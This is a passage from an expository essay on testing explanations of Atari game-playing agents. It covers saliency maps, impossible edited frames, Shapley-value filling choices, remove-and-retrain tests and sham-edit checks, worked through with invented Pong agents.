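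Atrey and colleagues grant that the Breakout experiments did not strictly need access to the game state. The Amidar experiments probably didn't either, since a researcher could repaint the digits in every frame, or erase an enemy and redraw it elsewhere before making the saliency map. Toybox made the edits easier and ensured that the renderer could draw the results. But the main improvement over ordinary saliency methods was that each edit changed something a person could name, such as the tunnel's position, and the hypothesis predicted what should happen.

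Atrey and colleagues studied two games and one training algorithm, which is enough to show that a plausible interpretation of a saliency map can be wrong, but not to estimate how often this happens. They call their choice of agent arbitrary and stress that they are studying methods of explanation. Their recommendation to use saliency maps as "an exploratory tool" is well supported in the sense that a map can suggest what to test, but testing it requires a separate experiment.

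In Pong, for example, a researcher using the three-part form could have written that the opponent's paddle is salient, that the agent has learned to locate the ball from that paddle, and that it therefore moves its own paddle toward the same height. In practice, the maps seemed reassuring. A map can suggest several hypotheses, and people tend to pick the one that matches how they would play.

### Responses since 2020

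Nobody appears to have repeated the three case studies with other agents or games. The most direct criticism, from Huber and colleagues, is that the study relied on manual inspection of saliency maps both to form and to verify its hypotheses. This is fair for the Breakout test, but in the Amidar tests the researchers chose their hypotheses by eye and then checked them with measurements.

Huber and colleagues responded by comparing five saliency methods computationally, which removes human judgment. Their procedure uncovers a frame pixel by pixel to test whether the highlighted pixels affect the network's output. It can't test whether an agent aims at tunnels, because nothing in the procedure corresponds to a tunnel.

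Beylier and colleagues took up the criticism more fully in 2025. They cite the finding that only 7 percent of claims had experimental support, and they require a behavioral test alongside any pattern in the maps. One such test was their recolored Breakout bricks, and for another they built two versions of Pong with a second ball. In the first version, only the original ball affected the reward. In the second, the agent also earned a reward for bouncing the added ball off its paddle. Agents trained on the first version had more saliency on the original ball, and agents trained on the second had more on the added ball.

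The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colors didn't change their preference. Agents from the first version also sometimes went for the unrewarded ball, which had kept some saliency. The maps correctly predicted behavior in a changed situation rendered by the game itself. But the claim was simpler than those about tunnels or avoiding enemies because it concerned only which of two objects mattered more. The researchers also averaged over many frames and agents instead of interpreting a single striking picture.

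Blüml and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from Pong, that altering the environment is the only way to explicitly expose an agent's reliance on shortcuts. This goes too far, because Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong shortcut by reading a decision tree. But tests that alter the environment now take much less work than in 2019, because the HackAtari collection by Blüml and colleagues has grown to more than 224 game variations.

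Many researchers still use saliency maps and check them by editing frames. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 32 works on saliency maps and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. Zuo and colleagues tested their 2024 method by removing the highlighted regions from frames, without changing the game state.

Maier and colleagues accept the conclusion that saliency maps are exploratory and seek a way to check explanation methods against a known answer. They cite a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor of the same family as the Atari's. The methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip worked. Maier's group rebuilt the console so that a researcher can compute gradients from a pixel back to the memory and the program, then compare an explanation with the mechanism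 that produced the pixel. So far, they have demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen. The rebuilt console could show that a saliency method gives wrong answers about a known machine, but it does not make the agent's own network easier to interpret.

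## Whether impossible frames undermine conclusions about what an agent tracks

Many observation edits produce frames that the game can't render, such as a Pong court with a grey patch where the ball should be. The argument against using these impossible frames to show what an agent tracks has four steps:

1. A claim that an agent tracks a variable is about its behavior across possible game states.
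2. Training constrains the network's output only for the frames it has met and for frames near them.
3. The network's response to an unrenderable frame may therefore differ from its response to any frame the game can render.
4. So a response to an unrenderable frame doesn't by itself support a claim about tracking.

### Objections to the argument

Tracking, by definition, concerns possible game states, but what counts as possible depends on where the agent will run. A robot's camera lens gets dirty, so a robot that can't cope with smudged images has a real fault, whereas an Atari emulator never smudges the ball. The argument also doesn't apply to conclusions that concern only pixels. For example, identifying the agents trained on hint pixels from their saliency maps required no claim about the game.

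Networks generalize, so an agent can often handle frames it has never seen, but its training data may have little to do with how it responds to something entirely new. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example from language. Suppose a network learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder that never appeared in training. The network can't have learned its output for the placeholder from the data, so that output depends largely on the designer's choices and the network's random initial weights.

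Agents also fail on unfamiliar frames that the game can render, as the Amidar agent did when one segment was already filled in. Those failures have a different meaning, because the altered board is a game state in which some moves are better than others. A grey patch over the ball, by contrast, corresponds to no ball height, so no particular paddle position is right. Atrey and colleagues write that the learned function "may not be well-defined" for such images. The network does give an output for any grid of pixels, but for these images no game state makes one output correct.

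It is also fair to object that a response that *may* differ might not differ in practice. A simple construction shows how much freedom the network has. Let A(f) be the height at which an agent aims its paddle when it receives frame f, and let Ψ(f) be the number of pixels in f with a shade that the game never draws. Ψ is zero for every renderable frame. A second agent could aim at

A′(f) = A(f) + cΨ(f)

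for any number c. The two agents play identically in every possible game state, so the claim that they track the ball is either true of both or false of both. But if a researcher covers the ball with a patch containing 40 pixels of an unfamiliar grey, their aims differ by 40c. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, describe a general version, in which any model belongs to a large family of models that agree on all realistic inputs and differ elsewhere.

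Experiments with image classifiers suggest this is a practical problem. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of photographs shown to a convolutional network, the type that most Atari agents also use. The network labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. It often changed its label even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was covered, its labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can leave some out of the calculation, mostly kept its original labels. A single patch on an Atari frame covers much less of the picture, so its effect may be milder.

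Impossible frames can still be useful evidence, which is why the conclusion includes the words "by itself". For example, generated frames helped people spot a flawed Space Invaders agent, even though the game may have been unable to render some of them. The argument applies when a researcher bases a claim about the game directly on the network's response.

### An agent that only seems to track the ball

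An invented Pong agent shows how this inference can go wrong. Heights run from 0 to 100, and the agent aims its paddle at

0.1 × ball height + 0.9 × opponent's height

When no ball is visible, the agent returns to 50, the middle of the court. If the ball is at 80 and the opponent is at 78, the agent aims at 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 78 = 78.2, which is close enough to hit the ball. The table compares this agent with a true ball tracker, which aims at the ball's exact height and also returns to 50 when there is no ball.

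| Situation | Invented agent's aim | Shift | Ball tracker's aim | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball at 80, opponent at 78 | 78.2 | – | 80 | – |
| Ball masked | 50 | 28.2 | 50 | 30 |
| Ball moved to 20 in the game, opponent fixed | 72.2 | 6 | 20 | 60 |
| Opponent moved to 20 in the game, ball fixed | 26 | 52.2 | 80 | 0 |

Masking the ball shifts the invented agent's aim by 28.2, nearly as much as the ball tracker's, so a researcher could easily conclude that the agent tracks the ball. But when the ball is moved in the game, the agent's aim moves by only 6 when it should move by 60, and the paddle misses the ball by a wide margin. The example is plausible, since many real Pong agents play badly when the opponent's paddle stops following the ball.

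This mistake can occur even when the frame is possible. Between points, Pong can show two paddles and no ball, so replacing the ball with background may produce a frame that the agent has often seen and has learned to respond to by returning to the middle. Masking is the wrong test of whether the agent tracks the ball's height because it compares a frame with the ball to one without it, and the claim requires comparing frames with the ball at different heights. Deleting the ball from the simulator would be just as misleading. If the researcher instead erases the ball at 80 and repaints it at 20 so that the frame matches one the game would draw, the edit gives the correct shift of 6.

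The effect of masking also depends on the moment the researcher picks. If the ball and the opponent are both at 50, the agent is already aiming at the middle, so masking the ball doesn't change its aim. The same is true of the ball tracker, so a saliency map made at that moment would suggest that neither agent uses the ball.

### An agent that tracks the ball but seems not to

A researcher can also get a false negative at other moments. Suppose another invented agent aims exactly at the ball whenever it is visible. Because the ball sometimes flickers, the agent has learned to aim at the opponent's height when it can't see the ball. With the ball at 80 and the opponent at 78, masking the ball shifts the agent's aim from 80 to 78. A shift of 2 suggests that the ball hardly matters, but if the researcher moves the ball to 20 in the game, the agent's aim shifts by the full 60.

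An impossible frame can produce the same false negative even when the researcher chooses the right contrast. Suppose the researcher erases the ball at 80 and repaints it at 20 in a shade the game never uses for the ball. If the network doesn't respond to this shade as a ball, the agent aims at 78, the opponent's height. The researcher again sees a shift of 2 and may conclude that the agent ignores the ball's position.

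### The dispute over realistic inputs

Researchers who explain other kinds of models have long disagreed about whether to test them on unrealistic inputs. Much of the dispute concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. To explain a model, researchers treat its inputs as the team. They reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average these changes over every possible order.

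The model can't run on half its inputs, so the researcher has to fill in the ones not yet revealed. Write x_S for the revealed inputs and X_rest for the others. There are two common ways to define the expected output:

- **Independent filling:** E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the values of X_rest come from the data as a whole, regardless of x_S.
- **Realistic filling:** E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where the values of X_rest are ones that normally occur together with x_S.

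For the first invented Pong agent, the inputs are the heights of the ball and the opponent. Suppose that both average 50 and that the opponent is normally level with the ball. These are the agent's expected aims:

| What is revealed | Independent filling | Realistic filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither height | 50 | 50 |
| Ball at 80 | 53 | 80 |
| Opponent at 78 | 75.2 | 78 |
| Both | 78.2 | 78.2 |

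With independent filling, revealing the ball adds 3 in either order, so the ball gets a credit of 3 and the opponent gets 25.2. With realistic filling, revealing the ball adds 30 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so the ball gets the average of 15.1 and the opponent gets 13.1. Both methods divide the same total of 28.2, but only independent filling reflects the weights of 0.1 and 0.9 that determine what the agent does when the two heights differ.

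Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent filling with an even simpler example. A model has two inputs that are always equal, and it outputs the first one. With realistic filling, the unused second input gets half the credit. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true features from the values plugged into the algorithm. To find out how an input affects the output, a researcher can change the plugged-in value without asking whether any real object has that combination of features.

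Frye and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that independent filling tests a model on inputs unlike its training data, where it may behave wildly. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. For 99 percent of the points, all 20 features were noisy copies of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. For the rest, the first five features copied the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the most credit to its first five features. With independent filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong even at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds at the highest. Realistic filling produced far fewer errors. Independent filling combined values from different data points, and the model classified many of the combinations as outliers.

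They also trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then adjusted it to reduce its direct dependence on sex. The original and adjusted networks made the same prediction in 98.5 percent of cases. With independent filling, the adjusted network appeared not to use sex at all, while realistic filling gave similar explanations for both networks. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) adds that someone could exploit this weakness. It describes earlier work in which researchers altered biased models only on unrealistic inputs, so that the explanations hid a bias that still affected every realistic decision.

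These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because "unrealistic" can mean either rare or impossible. A ball at 80 with the opponent at 20 almost never occurs in Pong, but the game can draw it. If the inputs are game variables, setting one independently is a state edit, provided that the game allows the combination. Setting pixels independently usually gives a picture that the game can't draw. Frye and colleagues illustrate the problem with fragments of a handwritten digit mixed with pixels from other digits.

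Janzing and colleagues' argument therefore supports testing a claim about tracking by moving the ball while the opponent stays where it is. Frye and colleagues' objection is strongest against pixel edits, but their outlier experiment also gives reason for caution about state edits, because a rare combination of variables can itself be a signal. An agent might respond to the mismatch between the ball's height and the opponent's rather than to either height, and a researcher who made only one such edit could not tell which.

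Researchers must also choose whether to count indirect effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes setting an input and counting both its direct effect and its effects through other inputs. If the researcher moves the ball to 20 and waits until the opponent has followed it there, the first invented agent aims at 20, a shift of 58.2. Nearly all of this shift comes through the opponent. The agent depends on the ball in ordinary play, but it barely tracks the ball under the definition of tracking, which holds everything else fixed.

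### What the network computes and what the agent tracks

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between the two methods depends on the purpose. In one example, they used each method to rank loan applicants' features by importance to a model that predicted default, then set the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the rankings from independent filling, because realistic filling gives credit to features the model doesn't use.

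In a second example, they simulated a cancer drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Realistic filling found more of the 40, because it spread credit from the few genes the model had picked out to others that rise and fall with them. This helps a biologist who wants to know which genes to study next and doesn't care about the particular model.

Chen and colleagues consider independent filling the best choice for most explanations of a model. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticizes this preference because it separates the model from the setting where people use it, which makes the model's effects on them harder to assess. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

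Researchers can use any frame, even a smudge or random noise, to study what a game-playing agent's network computes, because the network gives an output for every frame. Hase and colleagues point out that when a researcher edits an input to a trained model and the output changes, there is no doubt that the edit caused the change.

The other question is what the agent tracks in its world. To answer it, the researcher needs frames from possible game states, including states that rarely occur in play. Recordings of ordinary play cover too few of these states, and arbitrary pixel edits include images that correspond to no game state. The researcher can use a fact about what the network computes to answer this question only if they also show that the edited frame represents the intended change in the game.

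### Averaging over the states an agent visits

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply realistic filling to agents. If only some features of a state are known, they define the agent's probability of choosing action a as an average over the states that the agent itself visits:

π(a | known features) = Σ p(s′ | known features) π(a | s′)

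Here s′ runs over all states in which the game isn't over, and p is the probability that the agent is in s′, given the known features. They prove that, of all policies that use only the known features, this one has the smallest average squared difference from the agent's action probabilities.

They also explain why they rejected two simpler solutions. One replaces unknown features with a special placeholder value, but an agent that has not trained with this value will not necessarily treat it as "unknown". The other trains a new agent that receives only some of the features, but that agent solves a different problem and may behave differently from the original.

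An example in the paper shows how much depends on this choice. A self-driving car reaches a sign that gives the direction and distance to its destination. Agent A uses only the direction and chooses randomly without it. Agent B turns right if either the direction or the distance is visible. When the whole sign is visible, both agents always turn right. For agent A, the direction gets all the credit for the turn, while for agent B the credit is split equally between direction and distance. The explanations differ only because the agents would act differently if part of the sign were missing, which might never happen on a real road.

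The averaging method avoids impossible inputs, but it doesn't separate variables that normally move together. For the first invented Pong agent, it would give roughly the result in the realistic column, crediting the ball and the opponent almost equally. Beechey and colleagues note that their framework also works with independent filling, which would separate the two.

The calculation is slow because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to estimate the averages. This network receives placeholder values for unknown features, but it learns what they mean from states the agent has visited. The agent never responds to a placeholder. The estimates still describe only the mix of states the agent meets in play, so a faster calculation doesn't solve the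 problem of the ball and the opponent.

### Training on edited inputs

Another approach is to make the edited inputs familiar by training on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new classifier on the edited images, and measures its accuracy. If the map is good, removing those pixels should remove useful information and cause a large drop in accuracy.

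Their results show how misleading a test without retraining can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with a fixed color and compared classifiers with and without retraining:

| Classifier and images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original classifier, original images | 76.68% |
| Original classifier, 90% of pixels removed | 0.5% |
| Retrained classifier, 90% of pixels removed | 63.53% |

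After the edit, the images still held enough information for a new classifier, trained on them, to get most of them right. Most of the original classifier's failure was therefore due to its inability to use these strange images. Without retraining, the edit would have seemed to destroy nearly all the useful information.

However, the retrained classifier is a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, so its accuracy shows what information the edited images contain, not what the original network used. Also, if two groups of pixels carry the same information, removing one may not lower accuracy, because the retrained network can learn to use the other. The researchers therefore remove pixels in stages and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

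In Pong, retraining could be a very misleading test of whether an agent tracks the ball. Suppose a researcher removes the ball from every frame and trains a new agent. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so the new agent might learn to play well by following the opponent. Its success would show that Pong can be played well without seeing the ball, but the original agent might still track the ball perfectly.

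Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found another weakness of ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring saliency maps before using them to remove pixels adds no information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, apparently because blurred maps remove connected areas. When they removed half of each bird photograph at random, retrained classifiers were right 71 percent of the time if the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28 percent if they formed a single rectangle. Scattered gaps leave most of the bird recognizable, so a map can do better in the test just because its highlighted pixels are close together.

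Hase and colleagues instead change how the original model learns. During training, they add a copy of each text with most of its words hidden but the same correct answer. The model's accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, while its accuracy on texts with hidden words rose by up to 22.9 points. Researchers can then hide words to test this same model, since it has trained on such texts. Jain and colleagues report a similar benefit for image classifiers trained on images with missing patches.

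For an Atari agent, this would mean training with masked frames from the start. The agent's reaction to a mask would then reflect its training, but the researcher would be studying a different agent, which may rely more on other objects because the ball was sometimes hidden. Training with masks also doesn't correct a wrong contrast. The first invented agent could have trained with masked balls and learned to return to the middle, and masking would still make it look like a ball tracker.

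### Checking an edited frame

The most direct check is to set up the matching game state in the simulator and compare the rendered frame with the edited one. Pixels that still differ after shrinking and greyscaling both frames are the ones to suspect.

A second check is a sham edit, which makes a similar change to the picture without changing the object of interest. For a grey patch over the ball, the sham is a patch of the same size and shade on an empty part of the court nearby. Suppose the patch over the ball shifts the agent's aim by 28 and the sham patch shifts it by 24. Most of the effect could then be a reaction to grey patches. The remaining 4 may not measure the effect of hiding the ball, because the effects of a strange patch and a missing ball may not be additive.

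For a repainted ball, the best sham is to erase the ball and repaint it in its original place with the same tool, which should leave the agent's aim unchanged. In the false negative caused by the wrong shade, the sham would shift the aim from 80 to 78, just as the real edit did. This would show that the agent doesn't respond to the painted ball as a ball.

Researchers can also vary what fills the edited region. Jain and colleagues explained a convolutional network's decisions using eight different fill colors and found that the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. If a finding about an agent appears with black patches but disappears with grey ones or a blur, it depends on the fill, and researchers shouldn't present it as a claim about the game.

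A plausible-looking fill is not necessarily better. Hase and colleagues compared five ways to hide words and measured how much each reduced a model's accuracy. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was often more than 10 percentage points worse than the best method, possibly because a plausible word can change a sentence's meaning, while a placeholder only leaves a gap.

The first invented agent would pass the sham test and the test with different fills. A patch on an empty part of the court leaves its aim at 78.2, and any fill that hides the ball sends it to 50. These checks can detect a reaction to the edit itself, but they can't detect a wrong contrast. For that, the researcher has to move the ball. It isn't practical to make a state edit for every patch in a saliency map, but it is practical to repeat the few results on which a conclusion depends. The following table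 shows where the first invented agent aims when the researcher sets both heights in the game:

| | Opponent at 20 | Opponent at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ball at 20** | 20 | 74 |
| **Ball at 80** | 26 | 80 |

Ordinary play mostly produces the two cases in which the ball and the opponent are at the same height, and in those cases the agent aims exactly at the ball. In the other two cases, it aims close to the opponent. Testing both mismatches also helps check whether the agent is reacting to the mismatch itself, because an agent that returned to the middle whenever the heights differed would aim at 50 in both cases.

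Researchers without access to the simulator can still compare several agents trained the same way from different random starting weights. If the agents play alike but respond very differently to an edited frame, their responses probably reflect random differences in training more than anything they learned from the game. Similar responses are weaker evidence that the agents learned them from the game, because agents with the same network design may all react to a strange patch in the same way.
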